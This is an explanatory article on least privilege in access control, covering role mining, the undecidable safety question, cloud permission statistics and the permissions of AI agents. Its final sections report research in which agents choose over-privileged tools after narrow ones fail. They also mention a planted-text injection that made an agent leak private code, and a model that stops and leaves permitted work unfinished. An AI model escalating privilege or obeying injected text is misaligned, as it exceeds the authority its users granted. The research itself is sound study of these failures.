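
*Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) defines the basic version of the problem as finding a set of roles, no larger than a given maximum, that exactly reproduces a table of who holds which permissions. This is also NP-hard, though greedy methods again did well in Huang and colleagues' tests. On data generated from a known set of roles, their main method recovered roles that were on average more than 90% similar to the originals.

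A perfect solution to this problem may be no use for least privilege, because it also reproduces any access that people hold but don't need. Some versions of role mining allow the roles to differ from the table, but the table alone cannot show which differences would correct a mistake and which would stop somebody from working.

### Could O'Hara ever reach file X?

Even if everyone has exactly the right permissions now, they may be able to pass them on later. The 1975 tutorial that gave least privilege its standard wording illustrated this with a question: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" To answer it, an administrator would first check whether O'Hara is on the file's access control list, then whether he can change the list, whether he can change who may change the list, and so on. She would also have to consider everyone else who might give him access.

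Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could answer questions of this kind for any system. Their model consists of an access matrix and a list of commands that change it. A command checks whether certain permissions are present and, if they are, can add or delete permissions and create or destroy principals and files. For example, a command might let Sam give Joe permission to read a file if Sam owns it. The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular permission in a cell of the matrix that did not already contain it.

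They proved that this question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system. This is a stronger result than NP-hardness, because a faster computer or more time would not help.

The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can carry out any calculation a real one can. It has a long tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. It also has a list of internal states, and rules that set its next step. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

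Harrison and colleagues showed how to build a Turing machine out of permissions. Each cell of the tape becomes a principal, and each principal owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a permission that the principal holds over itself. The machine's state becomes another permission, held by the principal for the cell under the head. Each rule becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. When the head moves past the last cell, a command creates a new principal.

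The permission that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

The original question was whether a permission could turn up anywhere. Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* corrected two errors in the 1976 paper and proved that the question about O'Hara, which names one person, one file and one permission, is also undecidable.

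### Systems where the question has an answer

The proof relies on commands that can keep creating new principals. If a system cannot create anything new, its matrix has a finite number of possible arrangements, and a computer could in principle check them all. With three principals, three files and two permissions (read and write), the matrix has 18 yes-or-no entries and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible arrangements. Doubling the number of principals and files gives 72 entries and about 4.7 × 10²¹ arrangements. The question is therefore decidable for such systems, but Harrison and colleagues proved that it is still very hard.

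They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but considered these systems unrealistic. A command in such a system could not both create a file and make somebody its owner. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* list the question as undecidable even when permissions cannot be removed.

A more useful restriction appeared in the same year, in a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder now called the take-grant model. It has a small fixed set of rules for passing permissions on. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security*, reports that a computer can answer the question for this system in time proportional to its size.

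Undecidability is therefore a reason to limit how people can share permissions, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues made this point, and expected that people who verify operating systems already knew they had to work on restricted cases. They also noted that asking whether a permission can spread is useful only if the administrator first removes trusted people from the matrix. Otherwise the answer will usually be yes, because the file's owner can always give the permission away.

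### Working out what a job will need

Choosing roles well is only useful if N is right. If a manager asks for a copy of a colleague's permissions, software that covers them perfectly will reproduce all of the colleague's excess permissions. A greedy method that started from the right N would do much better, even if it added a few avoidable permissions.

For a program, software can look for N in the code. IAM Policy Autopilot, an open-source tool from the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS), does this. In *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026), AWS described the tool's output as a baseline that developers can refine as the application changes.

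No tool can find the exact N for every program, for the same reason that no algorithm can answer every safety question. A program that carries out a long calculation and then opens the salary file needs permission to read the file only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can tell, for every possible calculation, whether it will finish. A tool can avoid this problem by listing every permission the code might use, but the list may be too long. For example, if a program opens whichever file the user names, the code alone does not show which files it will need.

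Neither a person nor a task given to an AI agent in ordinary language has source code to analyze, so the usual alternative is to look at what access was used in the past. Such tools already exist for cloud systems. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, describes a method that takes an existing policy and a record of past access and produces a more restrictive policy. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER* (2026) presents a tool that narrows each rule granting access in a similar way.

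A log records the permissions somebody used, which can omit some permissions in N and include others outside it. It omits permissions that the job requires but nobody has had to use yet, such as the ability to restore files after a fire. If an accountant needs a permission on one day a year, a randomly chosen 90-day log has only about a one-in-four chance of including it. A longer log would include more of these rare uses, but also more access from duties the accountant no longer has.

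The log also includes access that the job did not require, such as a clerk looking up a neighbour out of curiosity. If employees share passwords, the log attributes one person's work to another. And people often don't request files they know they can't open, so the log may show little of the access they lack. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) criticises some earlier methods for failing to produce good policies when logs are incomplete or contain mistaken grants and refusals.

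More data and better rules can reduce these errors. *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) used 4.7 million AWS log entries to generate rules based on attributes of the user, the resource or the request. These rules produced less over-entitlement and less under-entitlement than a role-based method. But scoring a policy against logs means treating the permissions people used as the ones they needed. If the clerk keeps looking up her neighbour, a policy that lets her do so will appear to fit her job.

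A year earlier, Sanders and Yue had acknowledged in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (2018) that such policies are always imperfect. An organisation has to weigh the risk of granting too much access against the effort of fixing the policy when somebody has too little. It cannot determine from the log how much risk is acceptable, and the acceptable level may differ between a salary file and a lunch menu.

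## How far have access-control systems reduced excess access?

Access-control systems have reduced excess access most where one simple rule suits almost everybody, such as not running every program with an administrator's powers. They have reduced it less where permissions depend on a person's job, because N, the set of permissions the job requires, still has to come from a person or a log.

### Roles and attributes

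Under *role-based access control*, administrators attach permissions to roles and assign roles to people. When a payroll clerk asks to open the salary file, the system checks whether any of her roles includes that permission. In the *Access Control* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), Ross Anderson described a bank with 50,000 staff and 300 applications, or 15 million possible pairings of a person with an application. Most of the staff might fit into 40 or 50 categories, such as teller or loan officer, with only a few dozen people needing permissions of their own. With 50 roles, the bank has to set permissions for 15,000 pairings of a role with an application and then assign each employee a role.

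Roles address two habits that lead to excess access: copying a colleague's permissions and keeping old ones after a move. A newcomer gets the standard role, and an administrator can swap one role for another when an employee changes jobs. But a role fits a group of people better than it fits any one of them. If 30 clerks share a role and one of them handles pensions, the firm must either let all 30 open the pension file or create another role. A firm that keeps creating roles can end up like the retail bank with 11,000, and finding the best combination of roles for each person is computationally hard.

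Under *attribute-based access control*, the system applies a rule about the user, the resource and the circumstances of the request. One of Anderson's examples is a hospital rule that lets a nurse see the records of patients who are on her ward or were there in the last 90 days. If she moves to another ward, her access changes without anyone editing a list. Windows has had a version of this since 2012 and can give the same person different access on a work computer, a home computer and a phone.

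These rules reduce access that outlasts the job if the facts they rely on are correct and available. Early hospital systems checked the staff and patient databases for every request, so patient care depended on both databases working, and reliability suffered. Hospitals solved this by giving nurses ID cards with certificates for particular wards, though a certificate, unlike a fresh lookup, can go out of date.

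A rule can also allow more access than the job requires. On a 30-bed ward where patients stay five days on average, about 540 patients pass through in 90 days. The nurse can read all their records, including those of patients she never treated.

### Capabilities and the Solitaire problem

Roles and attributes limit what a user can reach, but on many computers any program the user starts can reach everything the user can. Miller and Shapiro used the card game Solitaire as an example in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). The game needs to draw in its window, respond to the mouse and keyboard, and perhaps save to one file. On the main operating systems of the time, it could do everything its user could, including search her email and sell what it found, without breaking any of the system's rules. Under what they called the *principle of least authority*, the game would get access only to the few things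 it needs.

They showed how to do this with two ways of copying a file in Unix. If a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file she might name. If she types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that interprets her commands) opens the two files and passes only those to `cat`. In an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with all her permissions but doesn't need them. A capability system would limit its access to the two open files.

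The user's command selects the files and grants access to them at the same time, so nobody has to work out N in advance. This works well when the user can name what the program should use. It helps less when she wants a program to find every email about a disputed invoice, because the program has to read the whole mailbox to find them.

Capabilities can also be hard to take back. Anderson noted that an open file in ordinary Unix works like a capability, and a program can keep using it for some time after the owner tightens the access list. Miller and Shapiro replied that programmers had solved this long ago. For example, an owner can share a file through a go-between program and later switch that program off, but she has to set this up before sharing the file.

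Miller and Shapiro also distinguished permission from *authority*, which includes what someone can do through others, and thought it unclear which of the two Saltzer and Schroeder had meant to minimise. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read it without having permission. An access matrix records only permissions, so every row could match its owner's job exactly while Bob still reads the file through Alice.

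### Just-in-time access

Just-in-time access replaces standing access with temporary permissions. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, describes two ways to provide it. An engineer can get access automatically for the length of an on-call shift, or she can request it when she needs it. For a request, the system may require a colleague's approval or a reason, such as a customer's support ticket number, and it withdraws the access afterwards. Software can check that the ticket is real and belongs to the customer whose data she wants to see.

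Suppose an engineer needs access to a live system for two hours a week. Just-in-time access cuts the time she holds it from 168 hours a week to 2, about 1% of the original. Someone who steals her password usually can't use it to enter the system unless they can also get a request approved.

During those two hours, however, she may have the same broad permissions as before. NHI Mgmt Group's *Unused cloud permissions are widening enterprise blast radius* (2026) criticized many just-in-time systems for this, drawing on material from Sonrai Security, which sells a remedy. A short window also gives less protection against reading than it appears to, since two hours can be long enough to copy a large database.

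Sometimes the system has no narrower permission to grant. For example, a program that updates a web server's settings often logs in as the user that runs the server, which also lets it stop the server or read its data. Barrett and colleagues recommended small, single-purpose interfaces instead. One such interface could accept a new settings file, check it, restart the server and do nothing else. But someone has to build and maintain an interface for each task.

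People asked to approve access find it hard to refuse a manager or somebody standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues considered an approval system of little value if people can't say no, and suggested letting approvers refer doubtful requests to a security team afterwards, or auditing a share of all approvals.

### Zero trust

Many companies used to trust any device on the office network. Under a *zero-trust* design, the system grants or denies each request based on information about the user and the device, regardless of network location. A laptop plugged into a conference-room socket therefore gets no more access than it would from elsewhere on the internet. Google built its own network this way in a programme called BeyondCorp.

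Zero trust removes the access people had just by being in the building, but it doesn't correct the permissions they've been given. A sales manager who should never have had access to the salary file can still open it from her approved laptop. The checks also depend on accurate records of people's groups, roles and devices, and Barrett and colleagues warned that poor data leads to wrong decisions.

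They advised companies to classify their data by risk and save the strictest rule, no permanent access for anyone, for the most sensitive data, because broader access can be useful. For example, letting engineers read most of a company's source code carries some risk, but it also helps them learn and fix bugs outside their own area, and it makes bad code harder to hide.

### Removing permissions that nobody uses

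Log-based tools reduce permissions after they have been granted. In AWS, IAM Access Analyzer shows when a user last used each policy and can generate a narrower one based on recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using the tool regularly to remove old access, but cautions that the policy it generates may be too strict.

This approach can remove excess access whatever its cause, whether a manager copied a colleague's permissions or an administrator forgot to withdraw old ones. It can also remove access people need, because logs omit rare uses and, as *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) points out, any part of a program that did not run during the recording.

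According to NHI Mgmt Group, companies identify dormant access quickly but struggle to remove it safely, because removing it by hand can break working systems. The group suggested quarantining dormant accounts by removing their permissions but keeping the accounts, so that anyone with a rare but genuine need can ask for access again.

### Do cloud accounts really use only 1% of their permissions?

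Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments, found that identities used just 1% of the permissions they held. An identity is any account, whether it belongs to a person or to a *workload* such as an app, a script or a virtual machine. Workload identities outnumbered human ones ten to one.

Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Microsoft did not make clear whether the 1% is an average across all identities. If it is, the active ones used about 2.5% of their permissions.

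The percentage also depends on how many permissions exist. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 across the main cloud platforms and found that over half of identities had access to everything. An administrator who holds 40,000 permissions and uses 400 scores 1%. If the cloud provider adds new services and her access covers them automatically, her score falls even though she is doing the same work in the same way.

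Microsoft also sold a permissions management product, and its report ended by inviting readers to try it and run a risk assessment. The 500 assessments may therefore have come largely from organisations that already suspected a problem. Another security company, Permiso, put the share of permissions used at 5.3% for 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. Permiso found that even products sold to improve cloud security used only 11% of the permissions their customers gave them.

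The difference between 1% and 5.3% suggests that neither number is precise, though both companies found that the great majority of permissions went unused. It is also hard to tell whether the problem was getting worse. Microsoft wrote that the gap between permissions granted and permissions used had grown since its first report, *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), in which more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. But the 2021 figure is a share of identities and the later one is a share of permissions, so they can't be compared directly.

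### Unused is not the same as unneeded

A permission that never appears in the log may still be needed, for example in an emergency. Barrett and colleagues described a *breakglass* mechanism, which lets a few engineers bypass the authorisation system when, for instance, a faulty update has locked everyone out. If nothing goes wrong, it can go unused for a year. Microsoft's method might count such an account as both inactive and dangerously powerful, yet deleting the account could leave the company unable to repair its systems.

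Use can be misleading too. Barrett and colleagues advised engineers to test emergency access regularly, so a well-run emergency account will show activity even when there has been no emergency.

An organisation can make emergency access safer without removing it. Google advised restricting it to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running and monitoring every use. On a zero-trust network, Google recommended that it work only from "panic rooms" with extra physical security, though Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that this means trusting a location after all. Reviewing each use with the team can also reveal when engineers are using emergency access for routine work, which suggests they need an ordinary tool for it.

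### Automated workflows on GitHub

A second widely quoted figure concerns GitHub, where developers store and share code and can automate chores such as testing with *workflows*. A workflow consists of jobs, which are made up of steps, many of them written by outsiders. GitHub gives each job a temporary credential for the *repository* that holds the project's code.

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows and reported that 99.8% were over-privileged because they could change the repository as well as read it. That figure is the share of workflows that kept GitHub's default setting. Only about 900 specified any permissions, and 62% of those were limited to read-only access.

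The researchers did not check what each workflow needed. They argued that most automated testing and deployment has no reason to change code. That is sensible as a general rule, but they found their repositories by looking for activity from GitHub's automation account, so their sample probably included many workflows that did need to make changes.

Most developers had also had little time to change the permissions setting. The researchers searched activity up to July 2021, and GitHub (2021) had introduced the setting only that April, with read and write access as the default.

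In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called this default "too permissive" and made it read-only for new organisations and new personal repositories. Existing ones kept their old settings. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin) followed 18,938 workflows in projects created before 2023, for which the default had not changed. The share of workflows that specified no permissions fell only from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024.

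A newer study, *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025, since updated with data from October 2026), compared permissions with need in 12,915 jobs from popular repositories. It used a published database to identify what each step needed, and counted a job as over-privileged if any step could use a permission that only another step required. By this definition, 46.3% of jobs were over-privileged. Most of the rest had at most one step with known needs. Among jobs with two or more such steps, 97% (5,986 of 6,175) were over-privileged.

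Much of this excess was harmless. Of the 39 jobs the researchers ran, 38 had more permissions than they needed, but the number fell to 14 when the researchers ignored permission to read public material. Excess permission to make changes is more serious, because an attacker who takes over one step in a job can use all of that job's permissions. In March 2025, attackers compromised a popular step and made it print passwords and keys to workflow logs, affecting an estimated 23,000 repositories.

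The same experiment provides a small test of how often unused permissions are also unneeded. In ten cases, a code-analysis tool had listed a permission that a step did not use when it ran. In six of them, the step never needed the permission because it used a different credential. In the other four, the step would need the permission under different conditions. For example, one step proposes changes to the code only if the job has modified some files. Deleting all ten permissions would therefore have caused four failures later on.

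Moazen and colleagues also built a system that limits each step of a job to its own permissions. In a typical over-privileged job, it reduced the number of steps that could make changes from six to one and added about 8% to the running time. It worked because developers write down a job's steps in advance and run them repeatedly, so the system can learn from those runs what each step needs.

### Newer figures for cloud and machine accounts

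Several companies that sell products to address the problem have published more recent figures. NHI Mgmt Group reported data from Sonrai Security on permissions that could do serious damage. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) covers excess permissions held by non-human accounts. In December 2025, Veza counted accounts that no longer had an owner in company staff records. Datadog examined credential age among thousands of its customers in *State of Cloud Security* (2026).

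| Source | What the company counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NHI Mgmt Group (Sonrai data) | Identities with sensitive permissions that did not use them in 90 days | 92% |
| Tenable | Non-human identities with critical excess permissions | 52% |
| Veza | Accounts with no human owner that still had permissions | 8% (824,000) |
| Datadog | AWS users with access keys whose oldest active key was over three years old | 30% |

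These results are hard to combine because each company counted something different, and small changes in wording matter. NHI Mgmt Group's own summary restated the first figure as 92% of *permissions*. Suppose nine identities each have one sensitive permission and never use it, while a tenth has eleven and uses them all. Then 90% of identities do not use their sensitive permissions, but only 9 of the 20 permissions (45%) are unused.

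Much of the excess access belongs to machines, which made up 87% of the identities that did not use their sensitive permissions. In its *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026*, Tenable found that AWS's AI services could take on roles with serious excess permissions in 18% of organisations.

Datadog's figures are the most useful for judging progress because it has measured the same things for several years, but they cover standing credentials and don't measure whether anyone needs the permissions. The share of AWS users with keys over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026, and Google's cloud had a similar increase. The share of organisations whose GitHub workflows connected to AWS using only short-lived credentials also rose, from 37% in 2024 to 54% in 2026. Organisations seem to be adopting safer, short-lived credentials for new work faster than they are removing old keys.

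### How Windows users stopped running as administrators

Windows shows how much changing a default can reduce excess access. In 2005, Chen, Dunagan and colleagues wrote in *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities* that most Windows users ran as administrators all the time, so an attacker who took over a user's chat program could control the whole computer. Users ran this way because many programs did not work otherwise. Microsoft had a list of 188 such programs, and the researchers found that both a *Bob the Builder* children's game and the tax program TurboTax needed administrator privileges.

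Developers wrote software that assumed users were administrators, so users remained administrators in order to run it. Windows Vista broke this cycle in 2006. As Anderson described it, even an administrator now browsed the web with an ordinary user's permissions, and Windows asked for an administrator's password when a task needed more. Older programs still had to work, so if one tried to change the registry, where Windows keeps its settings, Vista let it change a separate version instead of the real one.

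Windows Vista could give users the same modest permissions by default, without anyone working out what each job required, because most everyday tasks on a home or office computer need much the same access. When a task needed more, Windows asked the person at the keyboard, who usually knew what they were trying to do. The new default probably also gave developers a reason to fix their software, since programs that demanded too many permissions now interrupted their customers. Anderson gave no figures for the attacks this prevented. He noted that attackers often trick administrators into installing malicious software, which is why Vista also made it harder for downloaded programs to alter system files.

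Developers could also test whether they had found all the access a program needed. Chen and colleagues built a tool that recorded the security checks a program passed only because its user was an administrator. They then ran the program as an ordinary user and let it pass just those checks. All eight programs they tried worked this way, at least for the features they tested. A company can't test a sales manager's access like this, because it can't repeat her year of work with fewer files to see which ones she needed.

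Phones went through a similar change. In early versions of Android, people had to accept all the permissions an app wanted when they installed it, or do without the app. Most people accepted, and even torch apps requested access to the address book, which their makers could sell. Android 6 adopted Apple's approach of asking when an app first tries to use something, so people could relate the request to what they were doing. Granting access to contacts still exposed the whole address book, even if the app needed only one phone number.

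## Why is it hard to say what access an AI agent needs?

An AI agent can get a new task with every message, whereas an employee's duties shift from week to week. The agent might summarise a discussion in the morning and pay an invoice in the afternoon, so N, the set of permissions it needs, can change several times a day. Usually nobody writes N down, and the agent often starts with permissions that somebody chose for a different purpose.

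### Whose permissions does an agent use?

Coding agents, which write and edit software, usually borrow their user's permissions. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), such an agent has the user's files, credentials and network access as soon as someone installs it. Borrowing takes almost no setup, and it stops the agent from reaching anything the user can't. But the user's permissions cover her whole job, and the agent needs only those required for its current task, so it has too much access even if her own permissions are exactly right. The logs may also list her as the author of actions she didn't choose.

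Another option is a *service account*, which belongs to software rather than to a person. If several agents share one, it needs every permission that any of them needs. If one agent reads invoices and another updates the customer list, the shared account lets each of them do both. An employee may also be able to use an agent to see files she couldn't open herself, the risk NIST described in its catalogue. Microsoft (2026) warned that when agents share a secret, such as a password, nobody can tell which agent did something, and cutting one off is slow.

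Microsoft recommended giving each agent its own identity, with a named human owner and a stated purpose. An administrator can then see what that agent did and disable it without affecting the others. The agent can still collect excess permissions, much as employees do when they change jobs. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent only has to look for problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems too, and gives it more access than the repairs require.

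The security firm Compass Security lists three ways for an agent to log in through Entra, Microsoft's identity system: as itself, on behalf of a user, or through a user account of its own. One agent may use several of these. Microsoft wrote that teams consistently fail to say clearly whose authority an agent is using. After an incident, their logs may show which tool the agent used but not who authorised the action.

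Microsoft warns in its documentation that Entra also allows all access token requests from agent identities unless the organisation has set a policy to block them. The agent still needs permission for whatever it then tries to open, but the default for token requests is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access.

### Two tools out of forty

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of how far an agent's permissions can exceed what its task requires. A developer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one GitHub repository. The assistant reaches GitHub through a server that offers GitHub's functions as tools. For this task, the assistant needs two read-only tools, with access to that repository alone.

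If the developer connects the assistant using a classic personal access token, an older type of GitHub credential, with the general `repo` permission, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It can use all of them on every repository she can access. If she can access 30, the assistant has roughly 1,200 combinations of a tool and a repository, including 480 that allow changes, but the task needs only two combinations.

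GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one with read access to a single repository would have prevented a reported attack in which planted text led an agent to publish private code. But the developer's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires the assistant to change code, and the task after that may involve another repository. She can make a new token for each task, if she knows what it will require, or make one token that covers everything she might ask for, which will soon be about as broad as the classic one.

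The available roles may not match what an agent needs either. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that GitHub and Google Drive have permission models centred on people, with roles such as reader and maintainer. A maintainer role suits a person who looks after a repository for a year more than it suits an agent that has to change one file.

### Turning a request into permissions

A request in ordinary language leaves out a lot that a program's code would specify. Suppose a user writes, "Pay Bob the $100 we owe him." In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues criticised existing systems such as OAuth, a standard way to let one application act in another on a user's behalf, because such systems would give the agent general permission to make transfers. The request implies only one transfer of $100 to Bob. Even granting that one transfer requires somebody to decide which Bob the user meant and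 whether the agent may search her email to check the debt.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege for agents must be defined at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it has picked, which recipient or amount it may enter, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority it may pass to another agent. A basic access matrix covers only some of these. It can't specify an amount of money, or a rule that the model may see three lines of a file but not the rest.

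Some of an agent's access needs also arise during the work. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change a timeout, the time a program waits before giving up, in one file and carry the change through to a second. The agent starts with the first file and its tests, and needs the second file only while updating it. A nearby file of notes might look relevant but has nothing to do with the task. A fixed list of permitted files has to include the second file for the whole run, and whoever writes the list has to know in advance that the agent will need it.

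### More than one smallest set

Least privilege assumes that each task has only one minimal set of permissions, which may be false even for a precisely stated task. Xu (2026) studied the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the operations that each permission allows, in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*. The paper counted a set of permissions as minimal if it was enough for the task and no other sufficient set allowed only some of the same operations.

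Of the tasks Xu generated for Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach data in Microsoft 365, about 30–33% had two or more minimal sets. One such task is managing the applications registered with an organisation:

| Permissions granted | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|
| `Application.ReadWrite.All` | 243 | 153 |
| `AppRegistration.Create` and `Directory.Read.All` | 297 | 20 |

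An organisation worried about sabotage would prefer the second set, but one worried about leaks might prefer the first, because it allows 90 read-only operations and the second allows 277. Neither set contains the other, so it is impossible to tell from the permissions alone which is smaller. Microsoft publishes a privilege scale from 1 to 4, but for another task it gave the same level to two permissions, one covering 355 operations and the other 11.

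The problem was much rarer in Google's tables, at 3.2% of tasks built from whole resources, probably because Google divides its permissions more finely. Xu built the tasks from the tables themselves, so these percentages don't show how often working agents run into the problem.

### Can agents work out their own permissions?

Since the agent plans the work, it could be asked to specify the access it needs. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model received the instruction and the environment, then wrote a policy specifying which files the agent could read, write or execute. People had reviewed the correct permissions for each task, and software checked whether the agent could finish the work under the model's policy and whether an attack would succeed.

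Leading models often left out permissions the agent needed for its task while also granting it unused or sensitive ones. Telling them to be stricter or more generous would therefore fix one error and worsen the other. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help. Some settled more consistently on policies that were too broad, and others on policies that were too tight.

Models did better when they split the work into two steps. They first simulated the task and listed everything they might need, then questioned each entry. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

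Models seem to find it easier to choose from a ready-made list. Xu showed six leading models minimal and larger sets of permissions, all sufficient for the task, and told them to pick the one that granted the least additional authority. They picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, though in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. The tasks differed from those of Yan and colleagues, but the contrast suggests that models have more trouble working out what a task involves than comparing options they are given.

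The access a task requires may also vary between agents. As Xu noted, Yan and colleagues recognised that different agents can solve the same task in different ways, and so need different files. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under a series of security policies and found that the policies' effect on performance and cost varied by model.

### Which tool do agents choose?

An agent with more permissions than it needs might still do little harm if it always used the narrowest one sufficient for the task. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 544 simulated scenarios that each had a task, three narrow tools and three powerful ones. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The narrow tools go through the normal personnel process, with its checks and audit log. One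 of the powerful tools writes directly to the database, and another edits every company directory using master credentials.

Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could do the job alone, so the agent never needed a powerful one. But at first the narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, and the researchers counted its choice as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones.

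Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for a small model called Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but turned to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Employees at the multinational that Bartsch studied also found ways round obstacles, but they had usually lacked a permitted way to do the work, whereas these agents had one and gave up on it.

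Yang and colleagues then tried several ways to change this behaviour. Telling the models to use the minimum necessary permissions, and to retry tools at the same level first, reduced the problem but helped less as errors accumulated. General safety training did not reliably help. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from finding the narrowest way to carry out a legitimate one. After the training, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was far better at refusing harmful requests, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

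Training models specifically to limit their use of privilege worked better. The researchers gave models worked examples of reasoning about privilege, then rewarded them for finishing with narrow tools and penalised them for moving to powerful ones too soon. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller with unfamiliar tools. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), by Tu and Tu, extended this approach to tasks that an agent actually executes. A summary in *Least-Privilege Post-Training for Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, in a small model, the share of errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

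A model's score depends heavily on the test. In *FORTIS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose among *skills*, which are written instructions for a type of task that also limit what the agent may do. The models failed on 35.5–52.7% of 600 requests, nearly always by choosing a skill with more power than the request needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 40.3%, compared with 2.6% in Yang and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues deliberately made the broader skills more convenient. For example, a narrow skill might require the name of a particular folder, while a broad one worked without it. They also didn't tell the models to use the least privilege.

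Even the layout of a screen can change how much access an agent chooses. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) tested agents on consent screens that ask a user how much access to allow. GPT6-Luna, a newer model, chose the least permission 64% of the time when the broad option was more prominent, 46% when it was preselected, and 40% when it was both. The agent completed every task in all three versions, so a test that measured only success would not have shown the difference.

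### Labelling tools with their privilege

Models may choose overly powerful tools because nobody has told them how powerful each one is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, with a label added to each tool's description. A narrow tool for updating an employee's manager might have the label "write, cost 3/10", and one that overrode the database "administer, cost 8/10". The labels did not restrict which tools the agent could use.

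The researchers also corrected for a weakness in the original measure. An agent that tried all three narrow tools once and then used a powerful one did not count as over-privileged, although every narrow tool would have worked on a second attempt. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the larger models, show how much this matters:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too soon | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished with narrow tools only |
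|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the first figure but hardly changed the last, because the model mostly tried more narrow tools before using a powerful one anyway. Combining labels with the instruction worked much better for this model, but on five of the eight models, fewer than a third of scenarios finished with narrow tools only, even with the best combination.

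Labels in the same format about response times did not reduce over-privileged choices on any model, so the content of the privilege labels mattered. Tool errors also mattered, since two of the small models used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when every tool worked the first time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but it finished only 19.9% of scenarios without help. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which was safe but would have left the work to its user. The models in this test were several months old by October 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

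### Do agents only inherit old mistakes?

Some writers think the trouble lies mainly in the permissions organisations had already granted. Cosgrove (2026) argued in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. Lorica (2026) made the related point in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that a mediocre model with broad write access can be more dangerous than a stronger one in a "tight box".

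Much of the problem is older than AI agents. Shared accounts, roles that grow broader than the work requires, and tokens that give access to every repository all caused trouble before agents used them. An ordinary script using a developer's classic token would have the same permissions as a coding assistant using that token. If an organisation removes excess permissions from its employees' accounts, any agent that uses those accounts will have less access too.

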